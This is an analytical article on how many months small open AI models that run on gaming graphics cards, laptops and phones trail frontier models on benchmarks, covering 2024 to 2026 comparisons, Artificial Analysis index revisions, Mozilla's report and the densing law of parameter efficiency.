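### Smaller models improve in 2024

Meta released Llama 3 8B on 18 April 2024. It was about the same size as Mistral 7B and ran on the same 16 GB laptops, but in Epoch AI's data it scored 30 to Mistral's 18 on GPQA Diamond and 41 to 25 on MMLU-Pro. Its LMArena rating was 1,225, which was 112 points above Mistral 7B and only 50 below the June 2023 version of GPT-4. A 50-point gap means voters would have chosen Llama's answer over GPT-4's about 43% of the time. In Meta's figures, Llama 3 8B scored slightly below GPT-3.5 on MMLU (68.4 to 70.0) and well above it on HumanEval (62.2 to 48.1),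 the test on which earlier Llama models had been weakest.

Five days later Microsoft announced the Phi-3 family. The smallest member, Phi-3-mini, has 3.8 billion parameters and takes 1.8 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight. Microsoft ran it on an iPhone 14 at more than 12 tokens per second and reported a score of 69% on MMLU. Taken at face value, these results mean a model about as good as GPT-3.5 could run on a phone less than 17 months after ChatGPT came out.

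A larger model from the same family gives some reason to doubt that comparison. Phi-3 Medium, which has 14 billion parameters, beat Llama 3 8B on two exams, by three points on GPQA Diamond and 13 on MMLU-Pro, but its LMArena rating was 24 points lower. If Phi-3-mini was also stronger on exams than on LMArena, people using it on a phone would have found it less capable than its exam score suggests.

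Later in the year, Willison ran Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had released in September, on his iPhone. It used less than 2 GB and generated 20 tokens per second. Eighteen months earlier, the Pixel 6 had needed 26 seconds for each token. When Willison asked the model for the plot of a Netflix Christmas film about a data journalist and a ceramicist, it produced an outline he calls "bland and generic", but he was impressed that such a small model could do it.

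Google's Gemma 2 27B, released on 24 June 2024, was the first model that could fit on a 24 GB gaming card and outscore a version of GPT-4 on LMArena. Its rating of 1,286 was 11 points higher than that of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. More than eight months passed before another small model in Epoch AI's data beat Gemma's rating.

Exam scores rose faster. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, released in September 2024, scored 47 on GPQA Diamond and 70 on MMLU-Pro. Claude 3 Opus, which had been one of the best models in the world in February, had the same scores. Quantized to 4 bits, Qwen2.5 32B needs about 21 GB of memory, close to the limit of a 24 GB graphics card.

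### GPT-4 on a laptop

On 9 December 2024, just after Meta released Llama 3.3 70B, Willison (2024) described his first experiments with it in *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop*. Meta said Llama 3.3 70B performed about as well as its 405-billion-parameter model. Willison used the same 64 GB MacBook Pro on which he had run LLaMA in March 2023, so in his case none of the improvement came from a better machine.

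The 42 GB model barely fit in the laptop's memory. On the first attempt it used up all the memory and crashed the computer, but it worked once he had closed his browser and code editor. In a 37 GB format, Llama 3.3 70B generated 8.7 tokens per second, not far below the limit of about 11 set by the laptop's memory bandwidth. By the end of the month he wrote that he rarely ran such models because they left little memory for anything else.

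Willison asked for a small web application that shows all the thumbnails of a YouTube video, and the model wrote a working one in a single attempt. He thought it was not as good as a version he had developed with Claude over several attempts. When the model wrote code to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the result was a jumble of ovals and grey circles.

For a more systematic comparison, Willison used LiveBench, a set of tests designed so that models can't have seen the questions in training. Llama 3.3 70B scored 49.78, between Claude 3 Opus at 48.51 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo at 49.83. Willison cautions that the model's instruction-following score, the highest of any model, probably raised its average. He also notes that LiveBench tested the full-precision version, so the compressed copy on his laptop was likely somewhat worse.

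Other models may have reached this level on a laptop earlier. In his review of the year, Willison also counts Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model he ran in November, as GPT-4 class. Qwen2.5 72B, released in September, is only slightly larger than Llama 3.3 70B and had a higher LiveBench score, 50.63. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* also gives it a higher score than Llama, 16 points to 14, on a later version of the Artificial Analysis index. A 64 GB MacBook could probably have run a model of this quality almost three months before Willison's post.

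Three days after his post, Microsoft announced Phi-4, which takes up roughly 10 GB at 4 bits. Epoch AI gives it a score of 57.5 on GPQA Diamond, almost double the 31 of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. On LMArena, however, Phi-4 was rated 1,258, 17 points below that version of GPT-4. Whether Phi-4 had caught up with a model 18 months older therefore depends on which measure is used.

### How long did each target take?

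The table below lists the first model known to have matched each version of the target while running on a high-memory laptop or a single graphics card. The lags for GPT-3.5 are counted from ChatGPT's launch and are upper limits, because the published comparisons leave out many of the small models of 2023.

| Target | Measure and score | Model that matched it | Device | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
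| GPT-3.5 (30 November 2022) | MMLU: 70.0 | Yi-34B: about 76, November 2023 | 64 GB laptop | 11 months at most |
| GPT-3.5 (30 November 2022) | SemiAnalysis composite: 75.7 | Qwen2.5 72B, September 2024 | 64 GB laptop | 22 months at most |
| GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | GPQA: 35.7 | Gemma 2 27B: 36, 24 June 2024 | 24 GB card | 15 months |
| GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | Willison's judgement | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, November 2024; Llama 3.3 70B, December 2024 | 64 GB laptop | 20–21 months |
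| GPT-4, June 2023 version | GPQA Diamond: 31 | Phi-3 Medium: 33, 23 April 2024 | 24 GB card | 10 months |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | LMArena: 1,275 | Gemma 2 27B: 1,286, 24 June 2024 | 24 GB card | 12 months |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 preview | GPQA Diamond: 42 | Qwen2.5 32B: 47, 17 September 2024 | 24 GB card | 10 months |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 preview | LMArena: 1,314 | QwQ-32B: 1,336, 6 March 2025 | 24 GB card | 16 months |

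SemiAnalysis found that no open model of any size caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and that model is far too large for a laptop. It describes Qwen2.5 72B as close to GPT-4o, which scored 95.5, so Qwen2.5 72B must have scored well above 75.7. But SemiAnalysis compared only a handful of open models from this period, and an untested laptop-sized model could have matched GPT-3.5 Turbo sooner.

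Small models matched GPT-4 on LMArena in June 2024, before any open model had matched GPT-3.5 on the SemiAnalysis composite. Combining these rows would lead to the absurd conclusion that GPT-4 was matched before GPT-3.5. Each measure gives a reasonable answer when used for both targets, but dates from different measures can't be subtracted from each other.

The ten-month lag for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond is the least convincing figure in the table. GPT-4's score of 31 is only about 12 questions better than guessing, and Phi-3 Medium beat it by four. The test was too hard for both models to separate them well. The lag also depends on the source used for GPT-4's score. *ChatGLM* (2024), a paper on a family of Chinese models, lists the March 2023 version at 35.7, and no small model in Epoch's data reached that until Gemma 2 27B, two months after Phi-3 Medium.

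The name GPT-4 also covers several models of very different quality. *ChatGLM* compares three versions on the same tests. Between the March 2023 and April 2024 versions, scores rose from 52.9 to 73.4 on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 67.0 to 88.2 on HumanEval, and from 35.7 to 49.3 on GPQA. A user who called a laptop model "GPT-4 class" in December 2024 probably meant the later versions. Willison's LiveBench comparison used the April 2024 version. Measured from that version's release, the lag was eight months for Llama 3.3 70B, which came within 0.05 points of its score, and about five months for Qwen2.5 72B. Counting from the original GPT-4 gives 21 months for Llama 3.3 70B because it includes the year in which OpenAI was improving GPT-4.

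## How long is the lag now on a graphics card, a laptop and a phone?

In August 2026, a model that fits on a gaming graphics card reached a score that frontier models had first reached four or five months earlier. The lag for a 128 GB laptop was about the same, despite its much larger memory. There is much less evidence for phones, but it suggests a lag of up to about 16 months for the most expensive ones.

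These figures are based mostly on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The graphics card and laptop figures apply on the day a new small model comes out, after which the lag grows until a better small model appears. By December 2026, people running models on a graphics card were probably seven to nine months behind the frontier.

### gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI released two open-weight models on 5 August 2025. The smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion parameters and runs on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. OpenAI said the model's results on common benchmarks were similar to those of o3-mini, which had come out six months earlier.

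Independent scores were lower. In Epoch AI's table from the same month, no model with up to 28 billion parameters scored above 49 on the Artificial Analysis index, while o3-mini scored 55. So gpt-oss-20b was at least six points behind the model it was said to match. The earliest frontier model known to have scored at least 49 is o1, at 52, so the lag was at least eight months rather than six.

Some of the confusion may come from the larger model, gpt-oss-120B. According to Artificial Analysis, quoted in Willison (2025), the 120B beat o3-mini but trailed o4-mini and o3. Artificial Analysis described the 20B only as the most intelligent model that a consumer graphics card could run. That claim is debatable, because Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 had come out a week earlier, scored 53 in Epoch's table and takes about 20 GB at 4 bits. Artificial Analysis may have had a smaller card in mind.

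### The index changed ten times in 2026

The Artificial Analysis index is still the most convenient measure for newer models, because it covers nearly all of them, large and small. But its scale keeps changing. The index had ten versions in 2026, from v4.0 in January to v5.0.2 in November, according to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* and the company's model pages.

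Some revisions only changed how answers are graded, while others replaced many of the tests. Version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro and two other tests on which models had become very good, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Version 4.1, in June, gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond in September, and version 5.0 introduced tests of programming, science and general knowledge in October.

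These are the scores of three models on different versions:

| Model | v4.0 (January–June) | v4.1 and v4.1.1 (June–September) | v5.0.2 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | about 55 | – |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 46 | 38 | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | – | 52 | 20 |

On the only version of the Artificial Analysis index that covers both models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 and the older Qwen3.6 27B scores 38. Qubrid's *Qwen3.8 27B benchmarks* gives the 38, as does a commenter in a forum thread that anana_ started, *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*. Comparing scores across versions would be misleading, because the latest score for Qwen3.8 27B is less than half the highest score for Qwen3.6 27B.

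The change from v4.0 to v4.1 also lowered the small model's score more than the large one's. Qwen3.6 27B lost eight points and GPT-5.5 lost about five, so the gap between them widened from 14 points to 17 although neither model had changed. This is probably because v4.1 gives more weight to agentic tasks.

Qwen3.8 27B's score of 20 on v5.0.2 is better than it looks, since the median for comparable models is 11 and Mistral Large 4 scored only 26 on v5.0. But estimating the lag requires comparison with an old frontier model, and few old models have a v5 score. Only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had a v5 score when he refreshed it on 2 November (Raschka 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*). Globaia switched its chart of AI progress since 2023 from the index to the ECI because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models. The latest version that allows a reasonable estimate of the lag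 is therefore v4.1.1, which Artificial Analysis retired in September.

### Graphics cards in 2026

The table compares each small model with the earliest frontier model known to have scored at least as high on the same, or nearly the same, version of the benchmark.

| Small model | Released | Score | Frontier model with that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | 49 at most (mid-2025 version) | o1: 52, 5 December 2024 | at least 8 months |
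| Gemma 4 31B | early April 2026 | 39 (v4.0) | GPT-5 at low effort: about 39, 7 August 2025 | about 8 months |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 April 2026 | 46 (v4.0) | Gemini 3 Pro: 48, 18 November 2025; possibly GPT-5 | 5 to 8.5 months |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 August 2026 | 52 (v4.1.1) | GPT-5.4: at least 51, early March 2026; or GPT-5.5: about 55, late April 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

Google's Gemma 4 31B reached the level of GPT-5 after about eight months, but only with GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting. Users can choose how much GPT-5 reasons before answering. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* describes the comparison, which Artificial Analysis published on 14 April 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, the same as GPT-5 at the medium setting. Neither comparison involved GPT-5's highest setting, which counted as the frontier in August 2025.

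That setting also explains the wide range for Qwen3.6 27B. If GPT-5 at its highest setting also scored 46 on v4.0, the lag is eight and a half months. If it scored 45, the lag is probably close to five months, counting from Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 all scored between 48 and 50 when v4.0 came out, and Gemini 3 Pro was available first, five months before Qwen3.6 27B. One point makes this much difference because frontier scores barely rose between August and November 2025.

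Qwen3.8 27B is the strongest case for a short lag. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, calls it "truly astonishing" and points out that it was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. It also equalled GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model but not a frontier one. GPT-5.5 had already passed that score in April, so matching Luna does not show that the lag had almost vanished.

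The choice of frontier model to compare against is partly guesswork. yaroslavvb lists GPT-5.4, from early March, as the first proprietary model to reach 51 on v4.1. If it also reached 52 on v4.1.1, the lag is just over five months. If it didn't, the next candidate with a known score is GPT-5.5, and counting from its release makes the lag a little under four months. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5, at 60, nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model in June, so GPT-5.5 had about 55.

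The move from v4.1 to v4.1.1 shouldn't matter much, since most models' scores changed by less than a point (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But GLM-5.2 rose from 51 to 53, so GPT-5.4 may have gained a point too.

These scores are for the full-precision model on a data-centre server, but a graphics card can only fit a compressed copy. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates that 4-bit compression typically lowers the score of a model of this type by one to three points. A copy of Qwen3.8 27B that scored 49 to 51 would be level with GPT-5.4 or an older model, which would make the lag at least five months. Five months is therefore a better estimate than four for someone using a graphics card.

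Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 only at its highest reasoning setting, where answers take a long time. It scores 44 at medium and 35 with reasoning off. On the current version of the index, the average task at the highest setting takes 28.8 minutes on a server that generates 64 tokens per second, so it uses about 110,000 tokens. An RTX 5090 would need 18 minutes at its theoretical limit of 101 tokens per second, and the fastest MacBook Pro would need 53 minutes at 35 tokens per second. Some of these tasks would probably run out of memory on a 24 GB card, where Tom's Hardware could fit only about 112,000 tokens of text.

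The team behind the programming assistant Cline called Qwen3.8 27B the first local model with frontier capability, according to Qubrid. But the top frontier score was at least eight points higher than Qwen's on nearly the same version of the Artificial Analysis index. When Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.1.1 of the index in September, no small model was known to have reached the 55 that GPT-5.5 had scored in April.

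Small models have improved only slightly since August. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which uses item response theory to compare models that took different tests. The method estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the models together. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, only Nanbeige4.3-33B is ahead of Qwen3.8 27B, by 306 to 303. Meta's Muse Glimmer is well behind at 267.

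So in December 2026, the best model a graphics card could run was still roughly equal to GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, which came out in March and April. The lag was therefore seven to nine months, up from four or five on the day Qwen3.8 27B came out. Epoch AI's average of six to seven months, based on an older version of this index, lies between the two. That makes sense, because it measured the gap between trend lines rather than the gap on release days.

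### The 128 GB laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* picks the highest-scoring open model for a 128 GB MacBook Pro at each of five dates. To qualify, a model must have been available by that date, fit into 128 GB in a usable compressed form and generate at least five tokens per second on the best MacBook Pro of the time. All scores are on v4.0.

| Date | Model | Compression | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
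| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 4-bit | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 4-bit | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 4-bit | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | about 4-bit, as published | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | mostly about 2-bit | 47 |

The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB throughout. Its bandwidth rose by about half, which made models run faster but didn't change which ones would fit. Nearly all of the rise in capability therefore came from better models and compression.

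The March 2025 entry is inconsistent with the article's rule. Qwen 2.5 72B was still available and still scored 16, so it should have remained the entry. Correcting this makes little difference to the trend. The score hardly moved for most of a year and then doubled with gpt-oss-120B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model.

DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, too many to fit on this laptop at 4 bits each. A developer known as antirez compressed it to 80.8 GB by storing the experts, which make up most of the model, at about 2 bits per parameter and the more sensitive parts at 8. Its score of 47 is for the uncompressed version, and according to the article, the loss from this compression is somewhat larger than the one to three points estimated for 4-bit models. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and takes up about a fifth of the space. Allowing for compression, it was probably at least as good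 on this laptop as the top-ranked DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Long texts also slow generation by 30 to 50 percent on recent MacBooks once they pass about 10,000 tokens, and the larger mixture-of-experts models are only marginally usable past 64,000. Many of the agentic tasks in newer versions of the index need more than that.

The article doesn't calculate a lag, but one can be estimated from the models it covers. gpt-oss-120B, released on 5 August 2025, beat January's o3-mini but fell short of April's o3, so the laptop's lag was then four to six months, shorter than the eight months or more for gpt-oss-20b on a graphics card. DeepSeek V4 Flash, released on 24 April 2026, was five to eight and a half months behind the frontier, the same as Qwen3.6 27B, which had come out two days earlier.

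By August 2026 a laptop's extra memory gave it almost no advantage over a graphics card. According to the thread that anana_ started, Qwen3.8 27B beat every open model with 40 to 150 billion parameters, roughly the range that fits on a 128 GB laptop at 4 bits but not on a graphics card. It also tied with the 31 July update of DeepSeek V4 Flash. A laptop owner willing to run that update at 2 bits might have reached the same score two weeks before the owner of a graphics card.

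### Is the laptop 4.7 times as intelligent?

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* divides 47 by 10 and concludes that intelligence on a laptop grew 4.7-fold in two years, or doubled every 10.7 months. It compares this rate with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Transistors can be counted, so "twice as many" has a clear meaning. But an index score is a weighted average of test results, so the ratio between two scores depends on which tests the index includes. Turning on Qwen3.8 27B's reasoning at the highest setting raises its score from 35 to 52 on v4.1.1, from 10 to 20 on v5.0.2 and from 262 to 303 on the Progress Index. Depending on the scale, that change would make the model 1.5 times, twice or 1.2 times as intelligent.

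The doubling rate also implies that the score will rise from 47 to about 102 by May 2027, which is above the index's maximum of 100. The article projects 75 for that date, which doesn't follow from its rate. The series is good evidence that laptop models improved a great deal on unchanged hardware. But the dates on which they matched particular frontier models are more useful than the ratio for measuring how far behind the frontier they are.

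### Mozilla's comparison by hardware

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, is one of the few organisations to have compared open models by the hardware they need. Mozilla said in July 2026 that the performance gap between open models and the top proprietary systems had shrunk to 3%. The updated edition of its *State of Open Source AI* report, published on 15 September, shows how much of that depends on the size of the machine. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the figures, which use data up to 1 September and v4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index:

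- The best open model on any hardware was three points behind the closed leader. This was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its file takes up about 1.56 TB, and Mozilla lists 64 or more data-centre chips for running it.
- The best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, ten points below the top.
- The best open model that fits on one GPU scored 40, which is 23 points below the top.

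The report also estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. That figure is based on a different kind of measurement by METR, a research non-profit, which times tasks by how long they take a skilled human and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla estimates that closed models manage tasks of 8 to 12 hours on this measure. Both the open and closed models ran in data centres, so the 4.4 months is not a lag for consumer hardware.

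The score of 40 for one GPU is puzzling, because Qwen3.8 27B had scored 52 on the same version two weeks before Mozilla's cut-off date. Mozilla's entry is probably Inkling Small, from the American company Thinking Machines. It scored 40, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*, and Tom's Hardware says a compressed version fits on a single B300, which is a data-centre chip. The model needs at least 180 GB of memory, more than five times what the best gaming card has. If this is the right model, "one GPU" in Mozilla's chart means a data-centre chip rather than a card people have at home, and Mozilla left out a much smaller model that scored 12 points higher.

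With Qwen3.8 27B included, the best model that runs on one gaming card scores less than a point below the best that runs on a whole server, and 11 points below the frontier rather than Mozilla's 23. The top score rose from about 51 in early March to about 63 at the start of September, or roughly two points a month. At that rate, an 11-point gap is a lag of five or six months, close to the lag found by matching individual models. A 23-point gap would be a lag of almost a year.

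TIME reported that Mozilla's chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy for open models. If so, it is odd that the hardware chart leaves out the best argument for running them at home.

### Phones

A flagship phone has room for about 9 billion parameters at 4 bits, but most models made for phones have 4 billion or fewer. These smaller models leave more memory for other apps and run on cheaper phones.

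K2 Horizon 7B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, is one of the best phone-sized models of late 2026. It has 7 billion parameters and takes about 4.6 GB at 4 bits. It scores 263 on the Progress Index, compared with 254 for Gemma 4 31B, a model more than four times its size. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, the leaders are a 3.7-billion-parameter version of K2 Horizon at 242, MiniCPM5-2B at 221 and Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B at 216.

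The lag for K2 Horizon 7B can only be estimated roughly and indirectly, because Progress Index scores for frontier models are lacking. The nearest model with a known score on v4.0 of the Intelligence Index is Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which scored 261 on the Progress Index and 43 on v4.0, one point above GPT-5 at the medium setting. If the two indexes rank these models the same way, a phone-sized model had reached the level of GPT-5 at medium by the end of November 2026, at most 16 months after GPT-5 came out. The same estimate applies to a 16 GB laptop, because no other model that fits on one ranks as high in the small-model list.

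This evidence is much weaker than the figures for graphics cards. It depends on two indices and an intermediate model, and a difference of a few points could change which models match. A 7-billion-parameter model can also store fewer facts than a 35-billion-parameter one, so the two may have very different strengths despite similar total scores.

Models small enough for an ordinary phone have to be compared with older models. MiniCPM5-2B has 2.6 billion parameters and scored 23 on v4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Llama 3.3 70B, which Willison called a GPT-4 class model when he ran it on his laptop in December 2024, scored 14 on v4.0. Models with known scores on both versions scored lower on v4.1 than on v4.0, so MiniCPM5-2B's lead is probably real. If so, within 21 months a phone could run a model that did better on this kind of test than the one on Willison's 64 GB laptop.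 Llama 3.3 70B roughly matched the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on LiveBench, so phone models took at most 29 months to reach that level. An earlier phone model may well have reached it sooner.

Google's Gemma 4 family also has two versions for phones, E2B and E4B. Neither is in the top dozen of Artificial Analysis's lists of small and tiny models. Apple builds its own model into iPhones, and the 2025 version has about 3 billion parameters. Apple doesn't publish it as an ordinary open-weight model, so it isn't in these rankings either. Its absence matters because most phone owners use only the model that comes with the phone, so that model determines the lag they experience.

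Speed and power limit phones more than test scores suggest. With a memory bandwidth of about 75 GB per second, a phone can generate at most 16 tokens per second with K2 Horizon 7B, or about 31 with the 3.7-billion-parameter version. If the larger model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the user waits at least ten minutes. If the phone draws 5 watts, a plausible figure for heavy use, that answer uses 5 or 6 percent of a 15 watt-hour battery. Phones also have no fans, so they slow down when the chip gets hot and may not sustain their first-minute speed for ten minutes. Switching reasoning off avoids most of these problems but lowers the model's test scores.

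A phone lag measured with HumanEval means little, because the coding test has only 164 problems and GPT-4o already solved about 90% of them. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so a phone model that equalled its score in April 2026 would have a lag of 23 months. That figure could be too short, because the phone model might still be far behind GPT-4o on longer programs. It could also be too long, if an earlier phone model reached the same score but was left out of the comparison.

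### Why do others say two years or more?

A chart from LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home, puts the average lag at about 25 months. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has described it as "on the order of years". Both estimates are far above five months, but people looking at the same models can reach such different figures by making different choices.

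The start date alone can account for most of the difference. Llama 3.3 70B was 21 months behind the original GPT-4 but only eight months behind the April 2024 version. The average lag will also be longer for the famous models of 2023 than for recent models, because other companies took so long to match GPT-4 at any size.

The device matters about as much, since most people own neither an RTX 5090 nor a 128 GB MacBook Pro. The lag in matching GPT-4 Turbo on an ordinary phone is at most 29 months, so an average phone lag of about two years would not be surprising.

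The lag also depends on what a small model has to match. Small models matched GPT-3.5 on MMLU within 11 months, but took up to 22 months on SemiAnalysis's mix of tests. Matching a frontier model at everything, including long agentic tasks and obscure facts, takes as long as matching it at the slowest ability to reach small models.

A two-year lag no longer fits the evidence for general test scores on a graphics card, though. A small model passed o1 on the Artificial Analysis index in under eight months, and Gemma 4 31B equalled GPT-5 at the low setting in about eight. Brundage's "years" could still be right for a stricter standard or a cheaper device. The first frontier models to score well above Qwen3.8 27B only came out in spring 2026, so it is too early to say how long small models will take to match them.

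## Why do models of a fixed size keep getting better?

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scores 14 points higher on the Artificial Analysis index than Qwen3.6 27B, a model of the same size that came out less than four months earlier. Small models have also overtaken much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B, according to a paper by the AI researcher Sara Hooker that Dubach cites in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*.

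Developers get more out of each parameter by training for longer, choosing better data, improving the model's design and teaching it to reason before it answers. They also train small models on the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation. The best-known estimate of the combined effect is the densing law, under which the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark score halves about every three and a half months.

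### How the densing law works

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, introduced a measure called capability density:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

The effective number of parameters is how many a standard reference model would need to get the same scores. If a 9-billion-parameter model scores as well as a 27-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 3. Nobody has trained a reference model at every size, so Xiao and colleagues estimated the effective number in four steps.

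1. They trained a family of six small models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on the same data. For each one they measured the loss L on benchmark questions, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. They then fitted a curve, L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β), where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants.
2. Models this small do little better than guessing on the benchmarks. To connect loss with scores, the researchers used larger, fully trained models and fitted an S-shaped curve, S = c ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d. S is the score, and γ is negative because a lower loss means a higher score.
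3. For each model they wanted to rate, they ran both formulas backwards, from score to loss and from loss to N, with D fixed at 1 trillion tokens. This gives the effective number of parameters.
4. They divided by the actual number, plotted the densities by release date and fitted a line to the highest ones: ln(ρmax) = At + B. Here ρmax is the highest density so far and t is the number of days since LLaMA's release.

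The preprint covers 29 open-weight base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The scores come from five benchmarks: MMLU, MATH, HumanEval, the reasoning test BBH and a second programming test, MBPP. LLaMA's density was below 0.1, while Google's Gemma 2 9B and the Chinese model MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The fitted value of A is 0.0073 per day, so density doubles every ln(2) ÷ 0.0073 = 95 days. The preprint's headline figure of 3.3 months comes from rounding A to 0.007.

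The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, it covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. That is roughly an 11-fold increase per year.

### Testing the law on GPT-4

Shrinking GPT-4 from an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters to 32 billion, a size that fits on a gaming card, takes log₂(1,800 ÷ 32) = 5.8 halvings. At 3.5 months each, that is about 20 months, which points to November 2024. At the preprint's 95 days per halving, it would be September.

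Willison ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which he counts as GPT-4 class, in November 2024. That date matches the line fitted by Xiao and colleagues, but they fitted it in late 2024 to models from the same period, so it was not a forecast. The date also depends on how one decides that a model has caught up. Gemma 2 27B equalled the original GPT-4's score on GPQA in June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4's release, which would mean that the number of parameters needed halves every two and a half months.

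GPT-4's true size matters less than one might expect, because an error of a factor of two moves the date by only 3.5 months. A bigger assumption is that GPT-4 was as dense as the best open models of its time. The same calculation can be done for large models with published sizes:

| Large model | Smaller model that matched it | Halvings | Predicted wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion (2020) | LLaMA-13B, February 2023 | 3.8 | 13 months | almost 3 years |
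| GPT-4, about 1,800 billion (March 2023) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, November 2024 | 5.8 | 20 months | 20 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Llama 3.3 70B, December 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months | under 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, 753 billion (June 2026) | Qwen3.8 27B, August 2026 (one point short) | 4.8 | 17 months | 2 months |

GPT-4 is the only one of the four that fits. GPT-3's wait was long partly because few developers worked on small open models before ChatGPT. Xiao and colleagues found that density on MMLU grew 50% faster after ChatGPT's release than before. The waits for the other two were short probably because the large models had low density. Xiao and colleagues make this point about Llama 3.1 405B, explaining that developers can rarely afford to train their largest models as thoroughly as their small ones.

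The densing law therefore describes how fast the best small models improved, at least on five benchmarks up to early 2025. It is a poor guide to when a small model will match a particular large one.

### Training on more data than is efficient

Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data. Meta trained the original LLaMA on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

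The cost of training is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

A developer with a fixed compute budget can use it to train a larger model or to train on more tokens. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that loss is lowest for a given budget at about 20 training tokens per parameter. LLaMA-65B was close to this ratio, at 22, but Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

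Training Llama 3 8B this way took about 7 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. That model would have had a lower loss, but at 4 bits it would take up about 50 GB instead of 5 GB. Meta trained the smaller model less efficiently, but everyone who runs it uses less memory and spends less time on each token.

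In the loss formula, training on more tokens shrinks the term bD^(−β) but cannot reduce aN^(−α), which depends only on the number of parameters. Each further increase in data therefore helps less. There may also not be enough text. The number of training tokens grew tenfold in the 14 months between LLaMA and Llama 3, and two more such increases would require 1,500 trillion tokens. Tsinghua University says the supply of public data can barely keep up with the demand for training data.

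The reference model used to calculate density is always trained on 1 trillion tokens, so training a model on 15 trillion raises its density even if its design is no better. Some of the 11-fold yearly gain in density came from training each small model on more data.

### Data quality and design

The value of good data is harder to measure. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the MMLU-Pro scores and training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After accounting for release date, they estimate that small developers would have needed 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to reach the same score, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek.

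Microsoft's advantage probably comes in large part from its data. It trained its Phi models largely on heavily filtered web pages and on synthetic text, which is generated by other models. If a larger model generates the text, this is also a form of distillation. But Phi models did better on exams than in LMArena's user votes, and MMLU-Pro is an exam, so the factor of 60 may partly reflect how closely Microsoft's data resembled exam questions.

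Changes in model design seem to have improved speed and memory use more than capability per stored parameter. Mixture-of-experts models can even have less capability per stored parameter than dense models. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, scored 43 on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, while the smaller, dense Qwen3.6 27B scored 46.

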